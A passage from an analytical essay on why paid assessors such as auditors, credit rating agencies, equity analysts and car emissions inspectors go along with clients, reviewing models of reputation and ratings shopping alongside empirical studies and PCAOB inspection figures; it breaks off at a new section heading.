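Coffee's idea of implicit collusion concerns markets with only a few firms, which need not agree on anything. If each has had a similar number of embarrassing failures, a company that leaves one cannot move to a firm with a better record, and *s* falls for all of them. Coffee argues that in a market with a dozen firms, a scandal might severely damage the firm involved. Fox doubts this. A firm with a quarter of the market audits so many companies that its failure rate is evidence of its standards, whereas a small firm's two scandals might be bad luck. Andersen had five or six scandals, and investors would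 have taken longer to see the pattern if those had been spread across three smaller firms. Fox is probably right about how users learn that one firm is worse than its rivals, but his argument is less helpful where all the firms have the same mediocre record.

Coffee's 2019 paper adds that the four remaining large firms may treat reputation as a "wasting asset", to be used up rather than maintained. This could follow from the condition above, because a firm can lose its reputation only once. Suppose that the firm with 2,000 clients loses 20 per cent of them the first time a falsehood comes out, and no more after that. Its first false approval has an expected cost of 4*V*. But once it is hiding 138 false approvals, it already has a three-in-four chance of exposure, and the expected cost of one more falls below *V*, so the firm gains by going along with the next client too.

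Something similar may happen after a reputation has suffered. *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, by Baghai and Becker, studies the rating agency Standard & Poor's after a procedural mistake shut it out of much of the market for rating bonds backed by commercial mortgages. The agency then eased its standards compared with other agencies rating the same bonds, and partly recovered its business. In DeAngelo's model, by contrast, a firm that has lost clients' trust cannot win them back by being lenient. The case is an imperfect test of this model because the original mistake was procedural, and the easing coincided with the recovery but may not have caused it.

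During a boom, users may stop caring about accuracy. Coffee suggests that investors in the late 1990s, like managers, may have welcomed statements rosier than the gatekeeper believed. Fox objects that this makes sense for sellers but not for buyers, who would overpay. A buyer would welcome the exaggeration only if they planned to resell to someone even more optimistic, and Fox thinks most buyers in a bubble simply believe in the growth. He finds the idea more plausible for analysts, whose optimism investors may enjoy for its own sake. For auditors, he puts more weight on a change in managers' pay. Once executives held large amounts of stock options, a strict auditor could cost them a lot of money, so they were willing to pay more for a lenient one. Audit firms also had more consulting to sell to satisfied clients. In the model's terms, the client became worth more to the firm, while users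 demanded accuracy as much as before.

Coffee's last explanation is that interests diverge inside the firm, which challenges DeAngelo's argument about size. If 500 equal partners share the firm's 2,000 clients, the firm still expects to lose 4*V* from a false approval, but each partner bears only one five-hundredth of that, or 0.008*V*. A partner whose bonus for keeping the client is 1 per cent of the client's value therefore gains more from giving the false approval than they expect to lose. If the firm doubles to 4,000 clients and 1,000 partners, the bond also doubles, but each partner's share of the loss stays the same.

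Fox's review describes how Andersen's audit team for the telephone company WorldCom concluded in a brainstorming session that WorldCom's managers could most easily exaggerate profits by recording ordinary expenses as investments. The managers were doing just that. According to Coffee, the team never tested for it because it wanted to please the managers and win more consulting work, even though Andersen as a whole would have gained a great deal from the test.

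A firm can counter this by promoting cautious people, having experts without client contact review close questions, and cutting the pay of partners who give in. Fox notes that punishing a partner for a false approval is awkward because the firm must admit that it made one. He also asks why such problems would last. If strictness maximised a firm's value, its owners would gain by enforcing it, and dysfunctional firms would eventually shrink or close. Andersen may have been one of these firms, caught before competition put it out of business. But the people who set partners' pay may themselves be close to retirement and have little stake in the firm's income ten years later.

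Some evidence suggests that depending on a client does not always make an auditor more lenient. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite research in which auditors reported more conservatively on clients that were large for the local office, whose loss should hurt the office most. Perhaps the failure of a big client attracts more attention and larger lawsuits, which would raise *p* and *D* along with *V*.

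### Models of credit ratings

Before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, rating agencies gave their highest grade, AAA, to many securities built from pools of risky mortgages. When these securities collapsed, the agencies denied having been deliberately lax, arguing that laxity would have put their reputations at too much risk. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) modelled that defence formally in *Rating the raters*.

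Investors in the model do not know whether a rating agency is committed to honesty or opportunistic. Its reputation is the probability they assign to its being honest, which they revise as the securities it has rated succeed or fail. An opportunistic agency can collect a fee now by giving a bad security a good rating, but it risks a default that reveals it as opportunistic. Mathis and colleagues found that reputation keeps such an agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. Once complex products are a major source of income, there is always some probability that the agency is lax, and when its reputation is good enough it inflates ratings with certainty.

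In this model, the most trusted agency is the least reliable. Investors give the most weight to its grades, so an inflated one is worth more to the issuer, and another accurate grade adds little to a reputation that is already high. The agency is strict while it builds up trust and lax once it has it, until a default ruins its reputation and the cycle can begin again. The result also means that DeAngelo's argument should not be read as showing that a large number of clients always keeps a firm honest. The risk of losing a thousand clients is a good deterrent when only one of them wants a favour. If all thousand sell the same kind of mortgage security and want better grades, the firm has more to gain from inflating grades as well as more to lose.

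To support their model, Mathis and colleagues report that the proportion of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA rose over eight years, other things being equal. This finding would also fit most competing models. A closer test would require data on how much each agency earned from each kind of product. *Seller paid Ratings* (2022) notes that American underwriters must disclose their commissions and proposes the same rule for rating agencies.

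*The Credit Ratings Game*, by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro (2012), models two kinds of investor. Sophisticated investors allow for the agency's incentives, while trusting investors take a rating at face value. The issuer sees the proposed rating before deciding whether to buy and publish it, so an agency that proposes a bad grade earns nothing. An agency caught inflating ratings loses future profits. Inflating ratings is profitable when there are many trusting investors, because they will overpay for a well-rated security and the issuer can share the gain with the agency through the fee. It is also profitable in a boom, when few securities default and the agency is unlikely to be caught.

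The most surprising result from Bolton and his co-authors is that adding a second rating agency can make the market less efficient. An issuer that dislikes one agency's rating can go to the other, and each agency has less to lose from being caught because it has a smaller share of future business. This is consistent with DeAngelo's point about the value of size. It only partly conflicts with Coffee's complaint about having too few firms, because Coffee is worried that users cannot punish a bad firm, while Bolton and his co-authors are worried that issuers can take their business away from an honest one.

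Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, also start from the idea that the value of a reputation varies with the economy, and they include the labour market for analysts among the causes. In a boom, investment banks compete for a rating agency's best analysts, so it costs the agency more to keep its ratings accurate at the same time as fees are high and defaults are rare. This can happen even if the users of ratings are not naive.

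In Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp's model, from *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), every agency honestly reports its estimate, and the estimates are right on average. But an issuer can collect several ratings and publish only the highest, and investors do not correct for this. The issuer gains little by shopping for ratings when a security is simple, because the agencies nearly agree, but when it is complex their estimates vary more and the highest may be far above the truth. More agencies give the issuer more estimates to choose from, so here too competition worsens the upward bias in published ratings.

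### How much shopping inflates an honest report

The size of this bias is easy to work out. Let two assessors measure the same client with independent errors that follow a normal distribution, average zero, and have a standard deviation of σ. Call the errors *a* and *b*. The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them:

larger of *a* and *b* = (*a* + *b*)/2 + |*a* − *b*|/2.

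The average of *a* and *b* is zero in the long run, so any bias comes from the gap between them. The difference *a* − *b* has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, and the average size of a normal variable with mean zero, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Half the gap therefore averages σ/√π, so a client that publishes the better of two honest reports looks about 0.56σ better than it is, on average. With three reports, the average bias is about 0.85σ.

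The effect can be larger than these figures suggest when the standard is pass-or-fail. Suppose a client's true quality is one σ below the standard. A single honest assessor would wrongly pass it about 16 per cent of the time. If the client can try three such assessors and needs only one pass, its chance of passing rises to about 40 per cent.

Assessors who read the same documents and use the same methods will make some of the same mistakes, so a client gains less by shopping for a favorable report. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, choosing the more favorable of two reports creates a bias of 0.40σ, compared with 0.56σ if the errors were independent. A user who knew how many reports each client had commissioned could subtract the expected bias. But users usually don't know, so they can't distinguish a client that published its only report from one that withheld two others.

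In Cole and Cooley's model in *Rating Agencies*, concern for reputation leads agencies to give sound ratings even though issuers pay for them. But some distortion always remains in the model, because those who buy ratings do not have to reveal them.

### What each model predicts

Since the models locate the fault in different places, they make different predictions about the data.

| Explanation | What the data should show | What would count against it |
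|---|---|---|
| Too small a bond | Small firms approve more false claims than large ones, and any firm is most lenient with the clients that matter most to it | Firms are as strict or stricter with their most valuable clients |
| Divergent interests inside the firm | Leniency depends on what the client is worth to the partner or local office | Partners with one dominant client are no more lenient than others in the same firm |
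| Weak liability | Leniency rises after courts or legislators make lawsuits harder | Reports do not change when the law does |
| Dependence on one line of business (Mathis and colleagues) | Standards slip as complex products bring in more of the agency's income, most of all at trusted agencies | Agencies with little other income are just as accurate |
| Trusting investors (Bolton and co-authors) | Ratings are more inflated in booms and when unsophisticated buyers dominate, and a new competitor makes them worse | Ratings improve when a competitor enters |
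| Shopping (Skreta and Veldkamp) | Published reports favour the client more as the product becomes more complex, while the full set of reports is accurate on average | Reports are just as biased where clients have only one assessor and must publish the result |

Inflated ratings in a boom are poor evidence for choosing between these explanations, because several of them predict such inflation. Reports that clients commissioned but never published would be far more useful. If assessors were honest and clients shopped around for favourable reports, the published and unpublished reports together should be right on average. If assessors skewed their reports to please whoever paid, the unpublished ones would be too favourable as well.

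## What financial records show about analysts, rating agencies and auditors

Researchers seldom see the reports that clients commission and then decide not to publish. Records on bonds and shares are a partial substitute. Several assessors often publish opinions on the same bond, and anyone can see later whether it defaulted. Economists can therefore check whether the assessor with the most to gain gave the most favourable opinion, and whether it was wrong more often. A company has only one auditor at a time, and almost every audit opinion is favourable, so research on auditors relies on less direct measures.

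### Analysts at the bank that sold the shares

Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, examined American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. They compared "buy" recommendations from each company's underwriter, the bank that had sold its shares, with those from other banks. Shares recommended by the underwriter's analysts had typically fallen in the previous month, while those recommended by other analysts had risen. Some underwriters seem to have been trying to prop up the price. Investors partly allowed for the underwriters' bias, as prices rose by an average of 2.7 per cent when the underwriter's analyst made the recommendation and 4.4 per cent when another analyst did. But over the two years after the companies went public, the shares that underwriters recommended trailed the others by more than 50 percentage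 points.

The underwriters' analysts may have been sincere. Michaely and Womack found that the same bank's recommendations did worse for its own clients than for other banks' clients, which rules out the explanation that some banks simply had worse analysts. But a company may well pick the bank that thinks most highly of it, so a bank would tend to win the companies it sincerely overrates.

Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, tracked the forecasts and job moves of roughly 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. Accurate forecasters were more likely to move to a prestigious house, but among equally accurate analysts, those whose profit forecasts were above the consensus did better. Accuracy mattered less and optimism more for analysts covering companies that their own house had underwritten, and for analysts in general during the boom of the late 1990s.

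Optimists may have had other qualities that employers wanted but Hong and Kubik could not observe, such as good access to company managers. But the study's result does not depend on analysts shading their forecasts. A bank can get favourable research by promoting people who happen to believe in its clients, even if they never write anything they think is false. An investigator who searched these analysts' emails would not find contrary opinions like the ones Spitzer found at Merrill Lynch.

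*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira, Wang and Zach, 2009) compared recommendations before and after the 2003 settlement and the related rules that followed the scandal. Afterward, analysts whose banks did business with a company were no longer more likely than others to recommend its shares, but they were still reluctant to publish a negative view. Optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative, but recommendations as a whole became less informative. The rules may not explain all of these changes, because many banks moved from five grades to three at about the same time, and the collapse in share prices had already made optimistic analysts look wrong. The remaining reluctance is easy to understand, since regulators can do little to punish an analyst for not criticizing a client.

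### What happened when issuers began to pay

Rating agencies once earned their money from investors' subscriptions. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974, so for four years the two agencies rated the same bonds but were paid by different parties. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used Moody's rating of each bond as a benchmark for S&P's. While investors still paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's. They rose only for bonds where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, because it could expect a higher fee or because the bond was of lower quality.

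This is a better test than a simple before-and-after comparison, because a change in the economy that made all bonds safer should have raised Moody's ratings too. Only the source of payment changed, and no consulting work or difficult client was involved, so the test also addresses a question the Enron case left open.

S&P's higher ratings after 1974 may have been accurate. Bonsall (2014), *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argues that a contract with the issuer gives an agency access to information the issuer would not otherwise share. Bonsall found that after agencies started charging issuers, they became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to agencies that investors paid. On this reading, S&P had been too harsh before 1974 because it lacked this private information, and getting it corrected the error.

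The pattern across bonds does not show which account is right, because an agency might be tempted to overrate weaker bonds, but inside information would also help most in rating those bonds. Bonsall has the advantage of looking at defaults, whereas the comparison with Moody's shows only that two agencies came to agree. Both accounts could be partly right, since an issuer that pays for a rating gains influence over the agency and also a reason to share inside information with it.

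### A third agency, and one that investors paid

Bolton and his co-authors predicted that a new competitor would make ratings worse. Moody's and S&P had dominated the business for decades until Fitch grew into a serious third agency. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) compared the incumbents' ratings as Fitch's market share rose. The ratings went up, matched the yields that investors demanded less closely, and became worse at predicting default. The weaker prediction of default is the clearest sign that ratings got worse, because the higher ratings alone might have been deserved.

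Fitch's market share grew unevenly across industries, however, and may have grown fastest in those whose companies would have received higher ratings anyway. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, reexamined the relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings and found none after allowing for unobserved differences between industries. This makes the prediction about competition much less secure than Becker and Milbourn's results suggested.

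Another newcomer, a small agency called Egan-Jones that was paid by investors, had the opposite effect. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. S&P's ratings became more responsive to the company's credit risk, and its rating changes carried more information. Xia attributes this to S&P's concern for its reputation, since investors could now see when S&P was slow to react.

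Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, and it had good reason to choose those that investors were already worried about. S&P may have been looking harder at them for the same reason. Even so, the contrast with Fitch is suggestive, because Fitch gave a dissatisfied issuer another agency to hire, while Egan-Jones gave investors a second opinion that the issuer could not suppress by refusing to pay. The number of assessors in a market is therefore a poor guide to how strict they will be unless one also knows who hires them.

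### Two departments with the same model

A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of debts sold to investors in slices called tranches. The safest tranches are paid first and usually carry a AAA grade. They lose money only if many of the debts default at once, so a rating agency's assessment of their safety depends heavily on how much it expects defaults to occur together. The agency enters this correlation assumption into its model, along with the credit quality of the debts.

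At one of the three leading agencies, a ratings department set these assumptions when a CDO came to market. It dealt with the investment banks and had to help bring in business. A surveillance department later monitored the same CDO with the same model but had much less contact with the banks. In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, Griffin and Tang collected both departments' figures for 355 CDOs issued between 2002 and 2007. They included only CDOs whose first surveillance report came within 180 days of the rating.

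Surveillance staff were more pessimistic. Their correlation measure was 14.9 per cent higher on average. They rated the debts at least one notch lower for 36.8 per cent of the CDOs and at least one notch higher for only 9.9 per cent. If the two departments had been equally honest, their errors should have gone in both directions about equally often. Together, the new assumptions raised the losses that a AAA tranche would have to withstand from 32.5 to about 34.1 per cent of the pool.

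Griffin and Tang tested several innocent explanations. Banks often sold CDOs before they had bought all the debts, so the pool might have changed between the two reports, but the gap also appeared in pools that were already complete or nearly so. Correlation changed by similar amounts whether the second report came within three months of the first or three to six months after it. The gap also existed before the mortgage collapse of 2007, so the collapse alone doesn't explain it. Surveillance staff might have been better at the job, but people in the industry generally believed that the ratings department had higher pay and more staff.

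Later downgrades supported the surveillance department's correlation estimates. The more its estimate exceeded the ratings department's, the worse the later downgrades of the CDO's AAA tranches. A difference of one full unit roughly doubled the odds of a worse downgrade, but the average difference was only 0.116, which raised the odds by about 9 per cent. The type of debt in the pool mattered far more. CDOs built from asset-backed securities, which included many mortgage products, had about 19 times the odds of a worse downgrade. The departments' disagreement about the quality of the debts did not predict downgrades. The comparison is good evidence that the department closer to the client was more generous, but its generosity explains little of the crash in CDOs. Both departments used the same model, so neither would have corrected a mistake built into it.

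Griffin and Tang also applied the agency's test for a AAA grade to its surveillance figures, and 19.7 per cent of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that failed. The agency had not downgraded these tranches before the surveillance date. This looks more like acquiescence than the first rating does, because by then someone at the agency had the less favourable figures. It is not proof, since the records do not show who read the surveillance reports or what they made of them.

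The yields investors demanded when the CDOs were issued did not reflect the later deterioration in the assumptions, as models with trusting investors assume. The gap between the departments' correlation assumptions was close to zero in the early years and widened during the market boom from 2005 to 2007, which several of the models predict.

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012), a larger study of 916 CDOs, found that a top rating agency often made the AAA portion larger than its main model allowed. The agency made bigger adjustments where the model had given the client a smaller AAA portion, and the CDOs with bigger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. Adjustments based on real expert judgement should have improved on the model's predictions, or at least not made them systematically worse.

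These records also show that agencies bent their ratings, though clients may have shopped around for favourable ones too. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with a single rating, even though investors paid extra for two. If selective clients and honest agencies fully explained inflated ratings, the tranches with a single rating should have been riskier, because the issuer may have dropped a second agency that would have rated them lower. The agencies also adjusted their results upwards when their competitor had used more lenient assumptions.

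### Fees, consulting and Andersen's other clients

After Enron, the obvious suspicion was that consulting income made auditors more lenient with their clients. American companies had only just started to disclose what they paid their auditors for consulting, and two groups of researchers reached opposite conclusions from the first year of disclosures.

Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) used early-2001 filings from about 3,000 companies in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*. Companies that paid their auditors relatively more for non-audit services more often just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts. They also had larger discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that rests on estimates and that a company's ordinary circumstances do not explain. Both are signs that managers were adjusting the figures. But fast-growing or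 troubled companies may buy more advice and have unusual accruals whoever audits them. When Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) allowed for company performance in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, most of the evidence against the auditors disappeared.

When an auditor has substantial doubt that a company will survive the coming year, it must add a going-concern warning to its report, which clients really do not want. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found that among more than a thousand financially distressed companies, those that paid higher non-audit fees were no less likely to receive this warning.

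The second study is stronger in one respect, because a warning of this kind directly measures what the auditor reported, whereas accruals measure what the company did. But it also examined the decision where auditors are most likely to be exposed. If a company goes bankrupt soon after a clean opinion, creditors and reporters will immediately scrutinize the auditor, so the model predicts that auditors will refuse to leave out a warning. A slightly generous estimate of bad debts at a healthy company is unlikely to attract such scrutiny. Auditors could therefore be strict about warnings and lenient about estimates, and both studies could be right. New American data can do little to settle this, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act stopped auditors from selling many of these services to the companies they audit.

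Eisenberg and Macey (2004), in *Was Arthur Andersen Different?*, tested whether Andersen was an unusually bad auditor by counting how often roughly 1,000 large public companies restated their accounts between 1997 and 2001. After controlling for size, region, year and industry, they found no significant difference between Andersen's clients and those of the other large audit firms.

That result counts against the view that Enron exposed one rotten firm. It fits Coffee's account, in which all the large firms have the same mediocre record, but it would also fit if all of them were good and Andersen was unlucky. Because a restatement happens only when somebody finds the error, a firm that quietly went along with its clients could have had fewer restatements than a strict one. Restatements were also so uncommon that a moderate difference between firms could have gone undetected.

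### What exposure costs

If the share prices of an auditor's clients fall when the auditor is disgraced, its signature was worth something to investors. Chaney and Philipich (2002), in *Shredded Reputation*, followed the share prices of 284 large Andersen clients after the firm admitted on 10 January 2002 that its staff had destroyed Enron documents. Over three days the shares fell by about 2 per cent more than market movements would explain. Shares in clients of Andersen's Houston office, which had audited Enron, fell further.

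Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The Market Reaction to Arthur Andersen's Role in the Enron Scandal*, concluded that other bad news explains at least part of the fall in the share prices of Andersen's clients, and possibly all of it. Many of those clients were in energy and related industries, which were hit by other bad news at about the same time. Prices might also have fallen because investors feared that Andersen would go bankrupt and leave them nobody to sue, rather than because they trusted its audits less.

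Germany and Japan help with that last difficulty, because auditors there faced much less risk from lawsuits. *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?* (Weber, Willenborg and Zhang, 2008) studied KPMG's German clients after it emerged in 2002 that ComROAD, a technology company KPMG had audited, had invented nearly all its revenue. The clients' shares fell by about 3 per cent around the main events, with larger falls at companies that had greater need of a credible audit. More companies than usual dropped KPMG that year. The study covers one firm's scandal and a handful of dates, so coincidence could easily have played a part. But a loss of insurance is a poor explanation for the fall in share prices, because the law already limited what investors could recover from the auditor.

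*Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012) describes a more serious case, that of ChuoAoyama, one of Japan's largest audit firms and a member of the PwC network. Japan's financial regulator suspended the firm for two months in 2006 after a huge accounting fraud at its client Kanebo, a cosmetics company. About a quarter of ChuoAoyama's clients left, and large companies and those with good growth prospects were more likely to go. The suspension also gave clients a practical reason to change auditors, so not all of them left out of concern for quality.

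This is probably the closest we have to a measurement of *s*, the share of clients that an exposed auditor loses. If *s* is a quarter, a firm should refuse to go along with misrepresentation by a client that provides half a per cent of its profit once the chance of exposure rises above 2 per cent. But the figure comes from a public scandal with an official punishment, and most exposures are milder.

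Some clients do not mind a disreputable auditor. *Auditors are Known by the Companies They Keep*, by Cook, Johnstone and colleagues, used 1.2 million employment records to compare misconduct among financial advisers at American broker-dealers. Broker-dealers that shared an auditor had very similar misconduct records. Misconduct was about half as important as a broker-dealer's size in explaining which auditor it had. Misconduct unrelated to fraud or false accounts also mattered, which suggests that auditors were avoiding embarrassment as well as lawsuits.

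The records covered 2001 to 2017. *Auditors' reputations linked to client portfolio, study finds* (Jackson, 2020) reports that auditors and clients with mismatched track records separated sooner than other pairs, and that pairs of highly reputable auditors and high-misconduct clients separated soonest. An auditor's history of accepting high-misconduct clients also predicted future misconduct at its new clients. The researchers warned against reading this as cause and effect, because lenient auditors may attract clients that were about to misbehave anyway.

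This kind of matching weakens DeAngelo's bond, and reputation may then sort clients between strict and lax auditors without making the market honest. A bank can learn something by looking closely at its auditor's other clients, but someone relying on a single audit opinion may not know whether it came from a strict auditor or a lax one.

### Inspection findings and false passes

Inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), created by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, review completed audits. Audit firms cannot influence which audits they choose. In 2025 the inspectors examined parts of 780 audits at 143 firms and found serious deficiencies in 23 per cent of those audits, down from 38 per cent in 2024, according to *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026).

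| Firms inspected | Deficiency rate, 2024 | Deficiency rate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four US firms | 20% | 8% |
| Six US global network firms, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

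The rates vary a good deal within the top group. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give 5 per cent for both Deloitte and EY, 9 per cent for PwC and 13 per cent for KPMG, with 64 audits inspected at each. BDO and Grant Thornton, the other two global network firms, had rates of 34 and 33 per cent. The PCAOB inspects audits of brokerage firms separately, and Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports faults in 66 per cent of those selected in 2025.

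A deficiency of this kind means that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence. The opinion may still have been right, so none of these percentages is a rate of false passes. According to PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, inspectors see only what the auditor kept and what the company published. They have no direct access to the company's managers or underlying books, so they often cannot tell whether the accounts were wrong. An audit with no deficiency can also be a false pass if the client forged the evidence skilfully enough.

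In practice, far more audits are found deficient than lead to restated accounts. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, reports that there was one restatement among the 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms in 2025. The firms' separate rates imply that about 39 of those audits were deficient. The same body's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021) reports that of 366 audits inspected in 2019, 25 per cent were deficient, 3 per cent had an incorrect opinion on the accounts or the company's internal controls, and 1 per cent led to a restatement of the accounts.

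That 3 per cent is the closest of these figures to a count of false passes. It is probably too low even for the audits inspected, because the inspectors could see so little. It also can't be generalised to all audits, because inspectors picked 71 per cent of the sample for its risk.

The industry has used such figures to argue that many deficiencies are trivial. Erica Williams, then chair of the PCAOB, disagreed. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Chair Williams criticizes restatements as indicator of audit quality* reports her objection that firms had signed these opinions without finishing the work needed to check the accounts. Her argument is sound, because investors paid for the accounts to be checked, and accounts can be correct even if nobody checked them.

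The sharp improvement in 2025 also calls for caution, because audit quality may not have changed that much so quickly. Figures in Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) and the later reports show that the Big Four's combined rate rose from 12 per cent in 2020 to 26 per cent in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 8 per cent within two years. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for its own fall from 37 per cent to 5 per cent over two years.

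CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) raises another possibility, which it admits is speculation, that the PCAOB's board may have removed some findings from the four firms' reports. The SEC had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff. Firms can challenge draft findings in private before publication, and the four firms' reports were dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. However, later figures show that deficiency rates also fell steeply at small American firms with little political influence. That is hard to explain as a favour to the Big Four, although inspectors could have become more lenient with everyone.

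### Why the audit evidence settles less

DeAngelo's model predicts that small audit firms will approve more false claims than large ones. Inspection rates measure incomplete work rather than false claims approved, but their pattern seems consistent with the prediction, at 8 per cent for the Big Four and 32 per cent for American firms with 100 or fewer listed clients. However, a large firm can pay for specialists, better software and people to review the files before inspectors do, so it would score well even if its partners were no more willing to challenge an important client. The rates also don't consistently fall as firms get larger. Unaffiliated American firms with more than 100 listed clients had a rate of 18 per cent, well below BDO and Grant Thornton.

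None of these studies directly tests whether weak liability makes auditors more lenient. In Germany and Japan, where lawsuits are a minor threat, clients still leave an auditor whose failures are exposed, so reputation alone gives auditors some reason to be strict. But this evidence does not show whether auditors became more lenient when American courts and Congress made it harder to sue them.

The best-supported prediction is that leniency depends on how much a client is worth to the people making the judgement. S&P's ratings rose most where fees were higher, and the CDO staff who dealt with banks were more generous than colleagues who used the same model. Shopping for ratings does not fully explain the ratings clients received, and researchers disagree about whether competition does harm. An equivalent test for auditors would compare partners in the same firm by how much each depends on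 a single client. PCAOB inspectors can examine how a firm pays, promotes and disciplines its partners, but by law any criticism they make of its quality control stays secret if the firm addresses it to the board's satisfaction within twelve months.

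## Records of inspections paid for by the inspected: cars, factories and hiring software

Car inspections allow something close to the comparison that is missing for audit partners. In many American states, licensed private garages test cars' emissions, and each result goes into a state database with details of the car, the garage and often the inspector. Economists can follow an inspector from one employer to the next, or see how a garage's results change when rivals open nearby. The pass mark is usually a number or a fixed rule, which leaves less room than an audit does for honest differences of judgement. Unlike published bond ratings, the database includes failures, and it covers the whole trade rather than just the few firms that caused a scandal.

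Car owners choose the garage that does their emissions test, and they pay for it. Most of them just want to pass, but the test exists to protect everybody else's air.

### Owners who come back after a pass

Hubbard (1998), in *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, found that private garages in California tended to help cars pass inspection, even though a garage that also did repairs could have made money by failing healthy cars. The benchmark was a set of roadside tests by state officials, who chose about 2,500 cars a year at random and did not penalise drivers whose cars failed. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001) estimates that private inspectors' help cut the failure rate from about 40 per cent to about 20 per cent, which would mean that about half the cars that should have failed were passing.

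Some of the gap could be innocent, because an owner can have a car tuned before a booked inspection but not before a roadside stop. But leniency also varied with what the inspector stood to gain. Similar cars failed much more often at chain stores such as Sears than at independent garages, and more often at firms with many inspectors, where each employee gains less from a customer's return. The leniency disappeared for newer cars at dealerships, where the manufacturer's warranty covered emissions repairs, so a failure cost the owner little. Employees at the large garages seem to have cared less about pleasing customers than the owner of a small garage would, whereas in Coffee's account of audit firms, a partner wants to please the client more than the firm should.

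The 2001 paper measures how customers reward leniency. Hubbard took 7,519 cars inspected at 29 neighbouring firms in Fresno in the autumn of 1992 and found the 1990 records of 2,704 of them. Among those inspected in the same county both times, 39 per cent of the cars that passed in 1990 went back to the same firm, compared with 25 per cent of those that failed. Hubbard estimated that failing one more car a month would eventually cost a firm about $98 a month in inspection revenue and $47 in profit. The profit figure is a rare measurement of *F*, the profit from going along with a client, although it leaves out any repair work the customer would have brought.

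Customers also avoided firms that failed many other people's cars. Regulators kept the failure rates secret, but customers seem to have heard about them from each other. Reputation therefore pushed these garages towards leniency. DeAngelo's bond works only if an assessor's other clients leave when they learn that it is lax. Car owners have no reason to leave, whereas an auditor's clients have some reason to, because they need investors to believe the audit.

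### The same inspector at another garage

A lenient garage might make its inspectors lenient, or it might attract inspectors who already are. To separate these explanations, *Ethical Spillovers in Firms* (Pierce and Snyder, 2008) used more than three million tests from a large northern state in 2003 and 2004. Of the 14,766 inspectors, 1,104 had worked at more than one garage and done enough tests at each to be useful. Together they had done about 868,000 tests.

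Pierce and Snyder estimated how lenient each garage was using only tests by the colleagues of the inspector who moved, adjusting for the make, model, age and mileage of the cars. They then measured how the inspector's own pass rate changed between garages. Inspectors who moved to a garage with a pass rate 10 per cent higher raised their own by about 1.8 per cent, so they mostly kept their old habits but adopted some of the new garage's leniency. The effect was much stronger at garages that did more than 1,000 tests in the two years, where about 40 per cent of the difference in pass rates carried over, compared with 12 per cent at smaller ones.

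The change was visible within the first month, and Pierce and Snyder could not detect any further drift. The inspectors seem to have picked up the local practice at once. If they had slid into bias by small steps they did not notice, as Laby argues assessors do, the change should have been gradual. The records cannot show whether they were responding to pay, instructions or their colleagues' example. Inspectors also chose when and where to move, and Pierce and Snyder say they cannot be certain of cause and effect without a randomised experiment.

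All of this assumes that an unexplained high pass rate reflects cheating. Pierce and Snyder checked whether garages differed by more than luck by randomly shuffling the cars among them 25 times. The real pass rates were more spread out than the shuffled ones every time. They also report that 33 per cent of the real garages fell more than one standard deviation from the average of the shuffled data, but this is weak evidence of real differences, since about 32 per cent of any normal distribution lies that far from its average.

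Better evidence of cheating comes from the emissions readings. If inspectors measured honestly, about as many cars should fall just above the legal limit as just below it. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that the number of readings dropped sharply just above the limit. When the state tightened the standard, more than half the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. In 2001, a covert programme in Salt Lake City found that nearly 10 per cent of garages openly tested one car in place of another.

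### When a rival opens nearby

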